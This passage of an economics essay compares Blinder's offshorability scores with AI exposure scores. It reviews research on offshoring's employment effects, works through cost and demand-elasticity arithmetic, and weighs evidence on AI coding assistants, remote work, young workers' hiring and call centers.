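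| **Offshorable** | data entry, programming, bookkeeping | sewing, factory assembly |
| **Not offshorable** | most legal work, college teaching, court reporting | roofing, child care |

The table below gives the scores behind these placements, and a few others. Blinder's published list omits nearly all occupations scoring below 25, so the table gives only an upper limit for them.

| Occupation | Offshorability (0–100) | AI exposure (0–1) |
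|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 100 | 0.94 |
| Data entry keyers | 100 | 0.83 |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 84 | 0.78 |
| Financial analysts | 76 | 0.46 |
| Sewing machine operators | 75 | 0.08 |
| Team assemblers | 65 | 0.23 |
| Sales managers | 26 | 0.44 |
| Court reporters | 25 or less | 0.96 |
| College teachers of English | 25 or less | 0.55 |
| Lawyers | mostly 25 or less | 0.43 |
| Elementary school teachers | 25 or less | 0.30 |
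| Child care workers | 25 or less | 0.16 |
| Roofers | 25 or less | 0.04 |

Most of the occupations that Blinder ranked as most offshorable also score high on AI exposure. Of the 59 occupations in his highest category, 50 have a clear counterpart in the exposure list, and 41 of those score 0.5 or more, compared with a little over a quarter of all occupations. Those that score lower include microbiologists and food scientists, whose laboratories could be abroad but who do part of their work with their hands.

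Offshorable jobs and AI-exposed jobs overlap least in factory work. Production occupations account for about 8.9 million of the 28.9 million jobs in Blinder's two offshorable categories, or 31 percent, but their average AI exposure score is 0.13. Anyone who used the full index to predict which workers language models will affect would be badly wrong about these jobs.

Robots could change this. Sewing machine operators rank second of 774 occupations on Sartor and colleagues' index of exposure to robots, while telemarketers, whose offshorability Blinder scored at 95, rank 772nd. Construction also ranks high, so roofing is safe from language models but not necessarily from robots. But the index measures only how closely the abilities a job needs match what robots are meant to do. Sartor and colleagues call it an upper bound, and it doesn't account for whether current robots work or are worth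 their cost.

Law and teaching are imperfect examples of exposed work that must stay in the country. Lawyers score 0.43, higher than about three fifths of occupations but far below programmers. College teachers mostly score between 0.4 and 0.55, while elementary school teachers fall in the lower half of the list. The AI company Anthropic (2026) explains the difference by noting that AI can grade homework but can't manage a classroom. On the index by Colombo and colleagues, most teachers are highly exposed but hard to replace, so whether school teaching counts as exposed can depend on the index used.

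Clerical jobs tied to an office or counter are better examples. Court reporters score 0.96, medical secretaries 0.69 and bank tellers 0.59, and none is on Blinder's published list. These workers were fairly safe from foreign competition because they had to be present, but much of their work is typing, filing and looking things up. Whether they will also be safe from AI depends on how easily employers can separate this paperwork from the tasks that require someone to be there. A clinic still needs someone at the desk, but perhaps fewer people than before.

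Within office work, too, financial analysts and sales managers are almost equally exposed to AI, even though their offshorability scores differ by 50 points. Sales managers' contact with customers keeps their jobs in the country, but AI can still draft their reports and forecasts.

The first premise of the comparison, that offshorable jobs and AI-exposed jobs are the same jobs, is partly true. An offshorable job outside the factory is probably exposed to AI. The reverse holds much less reliably, because many exposed workers deal with the public, need a license or have to be on site, so offshorability misses many of the workers AI is likely to affect.

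### Freelance projects as a direct test

Exposure scores are raters' predictions, and most of the scores in use date from 2023. A more direct approach is to test AI on work that people already do remotely. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent succeeds if its result is at least as good as a human professional's. All the projects are remote work, so no one has to guess whether distance is an obstacle.

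The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects when the index came out. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent at a high effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent in the same comparison.

In late 2025, whether a freelance project was remote was almost no guide to whether AI could complete it alone, even though many remote occupations had high exposure scores. Both can be true because an Eloundou score counts tasks that a person could do in half the time with AI's help, and a freelancer can save a lot of time with a tool that couldn't complete the whole project. A year later, the best model could complete about two in five of the projects alone. Blinder expected the range of offshorable work to widen over a decade or two, so an overlap measured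 with 2023 AI scores may go out of date much faster than his index did.

The 41.3 percent figure is for freelance projects, so it doesn't estimate the share of remote jobs that AI can do. A freelance project usually has a written brief and a finished product, whereas an employed bookkeeper also answers colleagues' questions, chases missing receipts and remembers what happened last year. Clients also can't know in advance which projects the model will get right, so someone competent still has to check the work.

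## What happened to the jobs that were rated offshorable

The second premise, that workers in exposed jobs later lose them, is hard to check for AI because most exposure scores are only a few years old. Blinder published his offshorability scores in 2007, so economists can compare them with what happened to those jobs. Over the following decade, the occupations he considered offshorable grew about as fast as the others. Economists who tracked actual service imports did find harm to some white-collar workers, though the average effect was small.

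### Job growth in 414 occupations

Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, matched Blinder's scores to Census Bureau data on 414 occupations and found no statistically significant relationship between offshorability and job growth. He gave a score of 25 to all the jobs missing from the bottom of Blinder's published list, which puts most of the workforce at a single value. The relationship was also insignificant when he left those jobs out, weighted occupations by size, or dropped some that matched poorly between the two sources.

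The scores did predict where working from home would grow. The share of employed Americans who worked at home rose from 3.3 percent in 2000 to 5.2 percent in 2017. In the last decade of that period, it rose most in the occupations Blinder considered most offshorable, a highly significant relationship. Blinder correctly identified jobs people could do at a distance, but he was wrong about where employers would send them. In a 2019 remark reprinted by Governing, he said he had "missed the boat" in thinking that lower wages would push the work "to India rather than to South Dakota".

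Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* quotes the New York Times reporter Ben Casselman on the occupations that Blinder called highly offshorable. Ozimek had data for 26 of them. Over the decade, 15 of the 26, including actuaries, had added jobs, and 11, including data entry, had lost them. Together the 26 had lost fewer than 200,000 jobs. The next category down, which Blinder called simply offshorable, had gained more than 1.5 million.

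Ozimek was then chief economist at Upwork, a website where companies hire remote freelancers, and his employer had an interest in the conclusion that remote work helps American workers. This is only a small concern for his main test, which used another economist's scores and public employment data. His evidence from Upwork's own records is weaker. He points out that American clients on the site hire more freelancers from the United States than from any other country, but most of their hires could still be abroad.

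Job growth also doesn't show how fast an occupation would have grown without offshoring. Suppose rising demand for software would have increased the number of American programmers by 30 percent, but employers sent a third of the new jobs to India. The occupation would still grow by 20 percent and look unharmed. People can also blame offshoring for job losses it didn't cause. Data entry, for example, may have shrunk because software let customers type in their own details.

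The decade also included the deep recession that began at the end of 2007. Construction workers, whose jobs can't move abroad, lost work in the housing crash, which made offshorable jobs look better by comparison. Factory workers also lost work, which made offshorable jobs look worse. It is not obvious which effect was larger. With so much else changing, a comparison of occupations could easily miss a moderate effect of offshoring. The test is good evidence against a loss of millions of jobs in the most offshorable occupations, but it is little help in judging whether offshoring put a smaller number of people out of work.

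Blinder had also allowed a decade or two for the work to become possible abroad, and the trend since 2019 looks somewhat more like his forecast. Revelio Labs' *American Companies Are Offshoring High-Paying, Remote-Friendly Jobs* (2025) covers multinational companies based in the United States. Between 2019 and 2024, their employment in roles well suited to remote work grew by 49 percent abroad and 34 percent at home, while employment in other roles grew by about 29 percent in both places. Some of the foreign staff serve foreign customers, and domestic employment still grew, so the figures are better evidence that companies shifted where they expand than that jobs were lost.

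White-collar employment as a whole has since weakened. *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (Axios, 2026) reports that finance, information, and professional and business services added an average of 569,000 jobs a year from 2010 to 2019 but lost 191,000 a year over the three years before its publication. By June 2026, employment in these sectors had fallen 2 percent from its 2023 peak, while employment in all other sectors had risen 3.7 percent, Axios reported. AI and excessive hiring during the pandemic may each explain part of the decline. These figures cannot separate the causes, but they limit how far anyone can extend Ozimek's reassuring result beyond 2017.

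### Layoffs and actual imports of services

In a 2008 survey, Blinder and Krueger asked roughly 1,900 people whether they had lost a job in the past three years. None of the three measures of offshorability was significantly related to reported job loss. Workers with licenses, by contrast, were clearly less likely to have lost a job.

This is weak evidence that offshoring was harmless. The survey measured the offshorability of each person's current job, which may not be the job they lost. A call center worker who was laid off in 2006 and then found work in a shop would count as someone in a non-offshorable job who had been laid off. Blinder and Krueger acknowledge this problem. They also adjusted for broad occupation and industry, which removes any difference in risk between, say, office work and construction.

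Liu and Trefler (2019), in *A sorted tale of globalization*, used data on actual trade. They followed white-collar workers from one March to the next in a federal household survey between 1996 and 2007. As they explain in an earlier draft, *A Sorted Tale of Globalization* (2017), they counted an occupation as tradable if it scored above 50 on Blinder's index, which gave them 38,719 workers. They then matched each tradable occupation to one of ten kinds of service for which the government records imports, such as financial services for financial analysts. This let them check whether workers changed occupation or became unemployed more often when imports from China and India rose faster.

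The table shows their published estimates of what ten years of growing imports did:

| Outcome for white-collar workers | Before the increase in imports | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Moved to an occupation that pays less on average | 21% | 28% |
| Moved to an occupation that pays more on average | 17% | 23% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.0% | 3.5% (imprecise) |

Average earnings across all white-collar workers fell by only 1 percent. But they fell by 15 percent among those who moved down and by 47 percent among those who became unemployed.

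The exact sizes are uncertain. In the draft, downward moves rose only to about 24 percent and upward moves hardly changed. The survey also overstates how often people change occupation, because coders sometimes classify the same job differently in different years. Liu and Trefler argue that these errors should not vary with imports, so the change is more reliable than the level. They count only services bought from unrelated foreign firms. If a bank moves analyst jobs to its own office in Mumbai, the trade does not appear in their data.

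Liu and Trefler's draft helps explain why Ozimek found nothing. They also compared all tradable white-collar occupations with all non-tradable ones over time, and found no relative increase in switching among the tradable ones. The effect appeared only when they used the growth of actual imports. Imports from poor countries were still small, with six developing countries, including China and India, supplying about 6 percent of American white-collar service imports in 2005. A high offshorability score was a poor guide to harm because most of the work it covered had not moved abroad.

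Crinò (2007), in *Service Offshoring and White-Collar Employment*, studied employers' demand for 58 white-collar occupations in 144 industries, nearly all of them in manufacturing. Between 1997 and 2002, imported services rose from 2.5 to 5.4 percent of the industries' spending on inputs other than energy. He estimated how this changed the demand for each occupation, then calculated what employment would have been in 2002 if service offshoring had stayed at its 1997 level:

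| Typical education in the occupation | Effect of service offshoring on employment |
|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree or more | +2.0% |
| Associate degree | −0.1% |
| Less than an associate degree | −0.4% |

These small totals hide larger differences between occupations. Within each skill group, tradable occupations tended to lose jobs, while complex occupations that were hard to trade tended to gain them. The published version, *Service Offshoring and White-Collar Employment* (Crino 2010), extends the data to 2006 and reaches the same two conclusions.

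Crinò had no direct record of each industry's service imports, so he divided the national total according to the industries' shares in 1997. This method would miss an industry that took up offshoring unusually fast. He also classed an occupation as tradable only if its work was routine. Because computers were taking over routine work in the same years, the effects of offshoring and software are harder to separate.

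In both studies, service offshoring reduced demand for some white-collar workers, but neither supports a forecast that a quarter of American workers would lose their jobs. Even when an exposure score correctly identifies the work at risk, researchers have to find out how much of it employers have moved and what they did with the savings.

### Why employers kept offshorable work at home

In Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg's model, a task takes more labor when it is done abroad. Suppose an American clerk costs $30 an hour and a clerk abroad costs $10. A task that takes an hour at home might take an hour and a half abroad because the foreign clerk has to deal with unclear instructions and corrections. It would then cost $15 abroad, so the firm would move it. If it took more than three hours abroad, it would cost more than $30, and the firm would keep it at home.

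Some of these coordination problems are hard to see in a job description. In 2026, the trade publication Outsource Accelerator described research finding that physically separated workers get less feedback and mentoring from colleagues, and that this hurts inexperienced workers most. An employer who hires a trainee abroad may therefore save on wages but get someone who learns the job slowly.

Splitting up jobs is also costly. If everyone at a firm spends 30 percent of the day on paperwork, the firm has to collect that paperwork into separate jobs before it can send the work to Manila. The employees who remain must then explain cases that they used to handle themselves.

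Moving work within the United States avoids many of these costs. Blinder and Krueger noted that hospitals were already sending X-rays to be read in cheaper places but, largely because of licensing, were sending them to Indiana rather than India. Ozimek's figures on working from home fit this pattern.

### How lower costs can bring jobs back

Even when work moves abroad, the employer may not have fewer domestic workers. Like the chair maker, it can use the saving to cut its price, sell more and hire people for the tasks that stay. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg call this the productivity effect, but their model deals with wages rather than the number of jobs. Kohler and Wrona (2010), in *Offshoring Tasks, yet Creating Jobs?*, added unemployment and showed that job creation can exceed job losses under some conditions. Wright (2013), in *Revisiting the Employment Impact of Offshoring*, also weighed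 the direct displacement of workers against an increase in output.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each cost $1,000 a week and together make 1,000 units a week, so a unit costs $100. Thirty of them do a task that costs half as much abroad, so the firm moves the task and lays them off. It now spends $70,000 a week on the remaining workers and $15,000 on the work abroad. A unit now costs $85, and the firm cuts its price by 15 percent.

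If sales stay the same, the firm has 70 domestic workers. To employ 100 again it must make 100 ÷ 70 = 1.43 times as many units, an increase of 43 percent. Whether customers will buy that many depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. For a large price cut, with an elasticity that stays constant, the formula is:

**new sales ÷ old sales = (old price ÷ new price)^elasticity**

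Employment recovers when (100 ÷ 85)^elasticity = 1.43, which gives an elasticity of about 2.2.

| Elasticity of demand | Units sold | Domestic workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 70 |
| 1 | 1,176 | 82 |
| 2 | 1,384 | 97 |
| 2.2 | 1,430 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,628 | 114 |

This example assumes labor is the firm's only cost and customers get the whole saving. If wages are only half of total costs, the same change lowers the price by just 7.5 percent, and the elasticity has to be about 4.6. The same is true if labor is the only cost but the firm keeps half the saving as profit. The example also holds wages fixed and assumes the firm needs every task in the same proportion as before.

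An elasticity above 2 is more plausible for one firm than for a whole industry. A firm that undercuts its rivals can take their customers, but some of the jobs it adds come at its rivals' expense. If every firm offshores the same task, the industry's total sales have to grow to make up for the lost jobs. Customers who pay less may also spend the difference on other things, creating jobs elsewhere that the example leaves out.

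Even if total employment recovers fully, the displaced workers may still be without jobs. At an elasticity of 2.2, all 100 domestic workers do the tasks that 70 used to do. The 30 who lost their jobs benefit only if they can do that work. If the offshored task was bookkeeping and the remaining one is design, the new jobs will probably go to other people.

There is some evidence that the savings are real. Amiti and Wei (2006), in *Service Offshoring and Productivity*, estimated that service offshoring accounted for about 10 percent of the growth in labor productivity in American manufacturing between 1992 and 2000. Crinò repeats a case from Bhagwati and colleagues in which a Virginia software company wanted to build tools for genetic research, but the project would have lost money if Americans had done all the work. The company went ahead once an Indian subsidiary took on most of the coding,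 and it eventually employed six engineers in the United States for each one in India. This is one favorable case, so it shows only that the effect can be large.

A firm's savings from moving a task abroad depend on how much cheaper the replacement is. In Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg's model, a firm saves almost nothing on the last task it chooses to move, because the cost of distance nearly cancels the lower wage. When communications improve, most of the gain comes from tasks already done abroad. Early offshoring may therefore remove jobs without lowering prices much, while later improvements in communications lower prices and remove few additional jobs. Kohler and Wrona likewise found that employment can rise at some stages and fall at others as offshoring becomes easier.

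### The same arithmetic with AI

If the firm in the example pays $15,000 a week for an AI system instead of a foreign office, nothing in the calculation changes. The cost of the AI system matters a great deal, however:

| Cost of the replacement, compared with the workers | Fall in price | Elasticity needed to restore 100 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 11.7 |
| 50% | 15% | 2.2 |
| 10% | 27% | 1.1 |
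| Free | 30% | 1.0 |

For a given set of tasks, AI that is barely cheaper than the workers is worst for employment. It displaces the same 30 people as very cheap AI would, but gives customers almost no reason to buy more. Very cheap AI is better for the firm's total employment, but it doesn't help the workers it displaces unless they can do one of the remaining tasks.

The remaining 70 workers are also less secure with AI than with offshoring, because some barriers that keep tasks in the country, such as time zones, do not apply to software. If AI later takes over another 30 workers' tasks at half the cost, the price falls to $70 and, if sales do not change, 40 of the original 100 jobs remain. Restoring all 100 would require a demand elasticity of about 2.6.

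The pace may also differ. To move work abroad, a firm had to find, train and manage foreign workers, and do so again each time it expanded. If many firms hired in the same city, wages there rose and the saving shrank. An AI system that can do a task for one firm can do it for thousands of others without anyone recruiting or training a new clerk for each. Its limits are computing capacity and integration, which includes connecting the system to a firm's records, changing how people work and checking the results.

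The difficulty of integrating AI into a firm's work could slow its adoption, much as the difficulty of coordinating work across countries kept much offshorable work at home. But software companies can solve some integration problems once and sell the solution to every customer, whereas each firm that opened an office in Bangalore had to learn to run it. The slow and partial offshoring of the decade after 2007 is therefore a good reason to doubt that high AI exposure must lead to job loss, but a poor guide to how quickly any losses would come.

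## Whether AI is cutting demand for remote and offshored work

Computer programming got the highest possible score on Blinder's offshorability index and also has one of the highest scores for AI exposure. Large firms have sent a lot of it to India, and coding assistants were among the first generative AI tools they bought. If AI reduces demand for work that can be done remotely, programmers should be among the first affected. So far, firms that adopted a coding assistant have hired fewer junior programmers but have not laid off more existing staff. The evidence on other office work is more contested, partly because the jobs most exposed to AI are also the ones people began doing from home during the pandemic.

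### Coding assistants and junior hiring

Firms that buy AI early differ from other firms, so a simple comparison between them can mislead. In the data used by Raymond and Dillon (2026) in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, firms that later adopted a coding assistant had hired heavily in the technology boom of 2021. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, these firms' technical hiring fell 10 percent relative to other firms, but their technical headcount stood 7 percent higher. Both differences largely reflect the earlier boom, though the first could be taken as evidence that AI destroys jobs and the second as evidence that it creates them.

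Raymond and Dillon avoided this problem by using contract dates. Microsoft's GitHub sells firms a platform for storing and reviewing code, and it schedules contract reviews with its large customers. It had already set the next review dates when it launched its AI assistant, GitHub Copilot, for large firms in January 2023. At such firms, lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers have to approve a new tool, and a contract review already brings them together. A firm with a review in February 2023 therefore tended to get Copilot sooner than one with a review in November, for reasons unrelated to its hiring plans. Larger firms tended to have earlier reviews, but adjusting for size hardly changed the results.

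The sample covers 5,414 multinational firms, which employ 38 percent of American programmers. Raymond and Dillon compared firms that had reached their review with firms still waiting for theirs. A year after the review, firms were about 19 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot, and their monthly technical hiring was 7.6 percent lower.

The review led roughly one firm in five to adopt Copilot. Many of the others would have bought it anyway, and the rest still had not. If the review affected hiring only through Copilot, the whole decline must come from the firms that adopted because of it. Dividing the fall in log hiring (0.079) by the rise in the share of firms using Copilot (0.193) gives 0.41, a fall of about 34 percent at those firms. The same calculation with quarterly data gives 29 percent, the figure that Raymond and Dillon emphasize.

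The 29 percent estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of about 61 percent to a rise of about 9 percent. The 7.6 percent decline does not depend on the division and is statistically significant, so the evidence that hiring fell is decent, but the evidence on how much it fell is much weaker. Two checks make other explanations less likely. Contract reviews held before Copilot existed had no effect on technical hiring. The later reviews had no effect on accountant hiring, which would probably have fallen too if the cause were a general budget cut.

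Separations, which include layoffs and resignations, did not detectably rise. Total technical headcount also hardly changed, because the average firm had 823 technical workers and hired only about 18 a month. At that rate, even a large cut in hiring takes years to shrink the staff noticeably.

The cut fell mainly on beginners in jobs that consist largely of coding. Quarterly hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 percent at the firms that adopted because of the review, with no detectable fall for experienced software engineers. The estimates imply a marked change in who gets hired:

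| Share of technical hires | Before Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Junior hires who enter coding-heavy roles | 72% | 52% |
| Hires in coding-heavy roles who are junior | 57% | 45% |
| Hires in other technical roles who are junior | 54% | 68% |

Copilot was only one reason programmers found it hard to get work. Average technical hiring across the sample fell by 29 percent between 2022 and 2024, which happens to match the estimated effect of adoption. Raymond and Dillon attribute between 10 and 51 percent of that decline to Copilot, depending on which firms they assume responded to it. Likely causes of the rest include higher interest rates and a correction after the hiring boom. Some of the beginners these firms did not hire may have found jobs at smaller firms.

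### Programmers in India

AI could make programmers abroad either more or less attractive to employers. Language models can reduce the disadvantages of distance by helping with language differences and explaining unfamiliar code to someone with no colleague nearby to ask. But firms may send abroad the work that is easiest to specify, which is also the easiest to automate. Employers may also find it less awkward to cut hiring abroad than near their headquarters.

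Raymond and Dillon looked for a shift in technical hiring toward India among the 4,509 firms that had staff there, and found no evidence of one. A year after the contract review, technical hiring was about 6 percent lower in India and 3 percent lower in the firm's home country. However, the margin of error on the Indian figure runs from a fall of about 35 percent to a rise of about 36 percent, so the result does not rule out the possibility that AI is sending more programming abroad.

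Indian employers' own figures also point to a slowdown. India's top IT firms added a net total of only 17 employees in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, according to a news report cited in *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026). The paper takes this as a sign of a sharp contraction in entry-level demand. That would fit what happened to junior hiring at the firms that adopted Copilot, but a net figure does not show whether the IT firms cut back on trainees in particular. Their clients may also have had reasons other than AI to spend less.

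### Remote work and AI in the same firms

There is much more data on remote work inside the United States. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, used online job postings to study whether firms that went remote during the pandemic later adopted AI faster. He measured adoption by the share of a firm's postings that mention generative AI. The share of remote jobs explains 43 percent of the variation in AI adoption across broad industry sectors, but only 11 percent across individual firms, where the contrast between office industries and the rest matters less.

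Desk work suits both remote work and AI, so firms could adopt both without one causing the other. Schubert therefore looked at firms under pressure to offer remote work because they competed for staff with many employers who could offer it. He estimates that a 10 percentage point increase in remote hiring in 2021 and 2022 raised the share of postings mentioning generative AI by 0.4 points by 2024. That is large relative to the average firm's share of about 0.1 percent. Comparing occupations within the same firm gives 0.7 points. An earlier version of the paper, *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2025), defined remote jobs more narrowly and gave estimates of 0.6 and 2.2 points, respectively, so the size of the estimates depends a good deal on the method.

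Schubert suggests that remote work made AI easier to introduce later, because managing people at home had led firms to move their data and procedures online and hire technical staff. The effect was more than twice as large at firms that required staff to come to the office, which suggests that some employers also turned to AI because remote work was going badly.

A job advertisement that mentions AI doesn't show that a job was lost, but the 2025 version also estimated AI's effect on remote hiring. That result does not appear in the abstract or introduction of the 2026 version. Schubert compared the tenth of firms most exposed to AI with a weighted mix of less exposed firms whose remote hiring had followed the same path before ChatGPT. After ChatGPT's release, the remote share of the exposed firms' postings fell by 3.4 percentage points relative to the comparison group, or about 19 percent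 of its starting level of 18.2 percent. UCLA Anderson Review's *Your Remote Job May Help AI Replace You* describes this as a 19 percent decline in remote postings, but the figure refers to their share of all postings. The number of remote postings fell both because their share shrank and because the firms posted fewer jobs overall.

The timing makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to AI. The gap opened in the last quarter of 2022, but ChatGPT came out only on November 30. Few firms could have reorganized their hiring around it within a month. Technology companies began large layoffs at about the same time, and many employers were calling staff back to the office.

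Freelance websites give more direct evidence, since nearly all the work sold on them is remote. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in which writing jobs on one platform fell by 2 percent, and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent, within four months of ChatGPT's release. In another study, demand for freelance skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell sharply, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24 percent. AI seems to have changed which kinds of remote work clients bought in these markets, but not to have reduced demand for every kind.

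### Young workers and three possible causes

Much of the argument about AI and jobs now concerns young office workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most AI-exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Employment of this age group in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other occupations (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

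Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4 percent. As with Copilot, the gap comes from reduced hiring. Young people in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before.

AI is only one possible reason that young workers' employment has grown more slowly in the occupations most exposed to it. Employers might have sent junior jobs abroad, or stopped hiring beginners because it is hard to train someone who works from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested both alternatives by looking only at occupations that people cannot do from home. They found the same pattern there and concluded that outsourcing and remote work cannot be the sole cause.

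This is a better test of remote work than of offshoring. The exposed occupations classed as impossible to do from home include bank tellers and receptionists, who do have to be present, but also bookkeeping clerks, whose offshorability Blinder scored at 84. An employer that requires its own bookkeeper to work in the office can still give the work to a company in Manila. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have no data on jobs that employers sent abroad, so offshoring could still explain part of the gap.

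They also adjusted their estimates for several rival explanations. The table compares young workers' employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, using firms with records since 2018:

| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap in growth, most exposed fifth minus least exposed (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17 |
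| Share of job postings that offer remote work | −15 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 |
| Interest rates, remote postings and degrees together | −8 (not significant) |

Adjusting for education changes the estimate the most, but this adjustment is also the hardest to interpret because very few exposed jobs resemble the unexposed ones in schooling. Graduates make up no more than 35 percent of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at college, adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. But if graduates who studied during the pandemic were less well prepared, the smaller, adjusted figure is closer to the truth.

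The trend before ChatGPT is another reason for caution. Exposed occupations boomed early in the pandemic and then lost ground. Their relative employment of young workers has fallen about 30 points since mid-2020, and roughly 13 of those points only reversed the boom. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* also documents a decline that began before ChatGPT could have caused it. But a return to normal should have stopped by late 2022, and the gap has kept widening since.

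Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think remote work explains more of the decline in the junior share of new hires than AI does. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They measured remote work as the share of an occupation's postings that offered it in 2021 and 2022, which has a rank correlation of 0.77 with AI exposure. When they tested the two measures separately, a two-standard-deviation increase in either predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share by 2025. When they put both into the same regression, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

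Their explanation is that beginners need supervision, which takes experienced staff more time when done remotely, and that beginners learn more slowly without colleagues nearby. Economists at the New York Fed similarly wrote that remote work had "meaningfully contributed" to the difficulties of young graduates, as quoted in Axios' *The career ladder's disappearing rung* (2026), though they added that AI may matter more in future.

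Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could with payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler use online résumés and define juniors by position, while the payroll study defines them by age. Schubert's work also suggests that if firms that went remote adopted AI sooner, a regression that adjusts for remote work may attribute some of AI's effect to remote work.

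Raymond and Dillon's study largely avoids this dispute for programmers. A firm's contract date has no obvious connection with how many of its staff work from home, so remote work is unlikely to explain why junior hiring fell after the review. It is still unclear how much of the decline in junior hiring outside programming is due to AI.

### Actual use and studies that find no effect

The Eloundou exposure scores estimate what AI could do in each occupation. To account for where people use AI, Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, weighted those scores by each occupation's share of conversations with Claude, the company's AI model. Occupations with higher weighted scores tend to have slower job growth in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections, a pattern the Eloundou scores alone do not show. Because the projections are forecasts, this is weaker evidence than a count of jobs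 lost would be.

Claude's users are also unrepresentative of the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026) report in *Who Uses AI?* that people in computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4 percent of American workers but account for 32 percent of conversations on the consumer version of Claude. When they reweighted Massenkoff and McCrory's score to match the workforce, the difference in projected growth associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure shrank from 0.70 to 0.38 percentage points. In their own analysis of employment up to 2024, replacing consumer conversations with those from business customers reversed the sign of the result.

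Heavy use also doesn't show whether AI is helping workers or replacing them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to separate the two using Anthropic's classification of conversations. Young workers' employment grew about 10 percentage points less for each additional standard deviation of use in which Claude did the task itself. They found no such slowdown where people used Claude to help with their own work. This is some of the best evidence that AI contributes to the gap, although it depends on the same unrepresentative users.

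Several studies find no effect on overall employment. According to Lambert and Schindler, Humlum and Vestergaard linked Danish surveys of AI use to government records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, found no widespread decline in AI-exposed jobs in the United States. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite that study to support their own finding that AI has not displaced workers across the economy.

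These results don't rule out a serious problem for beginners. If people under 26 hold 8 percent of the jobs in an occupation and their employment falls by 20 percent, total employment in the occupation falls by only 1.6 percent, which could easily be hidden by other changes in a national survey. A study of people who already have jobs would also miss those who never got one.

The payroll records are harder to reconcile with the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between young workers in the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 percentage points in the ADP sample but only about 2 in the survey, where it was not statistically significant. ADP's sample has too many large firms and too many exposed occupations to represent the country. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point to federal administrative records that show a pattern similar to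 theirs, but the national gap is probably much smaller than 19 percent.

### Call centers and the order of losses

Call centers are a useful case for asking whether AI first replaces work that has already moved abroad. The Philippines and India take many calls for foreign companies. Ravindran and colleagues report that voice AI in India increasingly handles routine requests such as password resets and order tracking. They cite an estimate from the consulting firm Gartner that labor makes up as much as 95 percent of a call center's operating costs, which gives employers a strong reason to try voice AI. Their examples of voice AI use cannot show how many agents have lost work to AI or whether employers cut jobs at home or abroad first.

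Employers have a reason to replace workers in rich countries first, because their labor costs more. In the earlier example, a task cost $30 when an American clerk did it and $15 when a clerk abroad did, including the extra time for corrections. An AI system that did the task for $20 would replace the American clerk but not the foreign one. It would have to cost less than $15 to replace both. Cheap foreign labor therefore gives offshored jobs some protection that the same jobs in rich countries lack.

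AI may already be cheap enough to replace offshore agents on simple calls. In price guides gathered by Ravindran and colleagues, an Indian call center agent costs 8 to 20 rupees a minute, or about 9 to 24 cents, and a professionally managed voice AI costs 4 to 9 rupees. They describe the human as four to five times as expensive, but by their own ranges the difference is about double. Most of the prices come from companies that sell AI or outsourcing. Ravindran and colleagues also cite a Gartner forecast that, by 2030, resolving a customer's problem with generative AI will cost over $3, more than many offshore agents cost. If so, employers could return some of the work to people.

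The way firms organized offshoring has the opposite effect. Before a firm could send calls abroad, it had to separate them from other work, write scripts and find a way to check quality from a distance. An AI system needs much the same preparation. The firm may also be able to cut offshored work by letting a contract expire, without dismissing its own employees. On these grounds, jobs that have already moved abroad should be among the first that AI replaces.

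The slowdown at Indian IT firms fits this second argument only loosely, because it does not show that employers spared similar jobs in rich countries. Raymond and Dillon's comparison of India with firms' home countries is too imprecise to settle the question. AI may replace routine work first, wherever it is done, and leave difficult calls to people. Ravindran and colleagues say AI still handles calls badly when the caller raises several problems at once or switches between languages. They also cite the payments company Klarna as a firm that automated too much of its customer service and had to reverse course.

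Whether AI displaces offshore or domestic workers first matters politically because workers vote where they live. If an American bank replaces 1,000 call center agents in Manila with software, any backlash would come in the Philippines, where the government can do little about a decision made in New York. If the bank replaces agents in Arizona instead, American voters lose their jobs, but they may blame offshoring if the bank is also hiring in Manila at the time.

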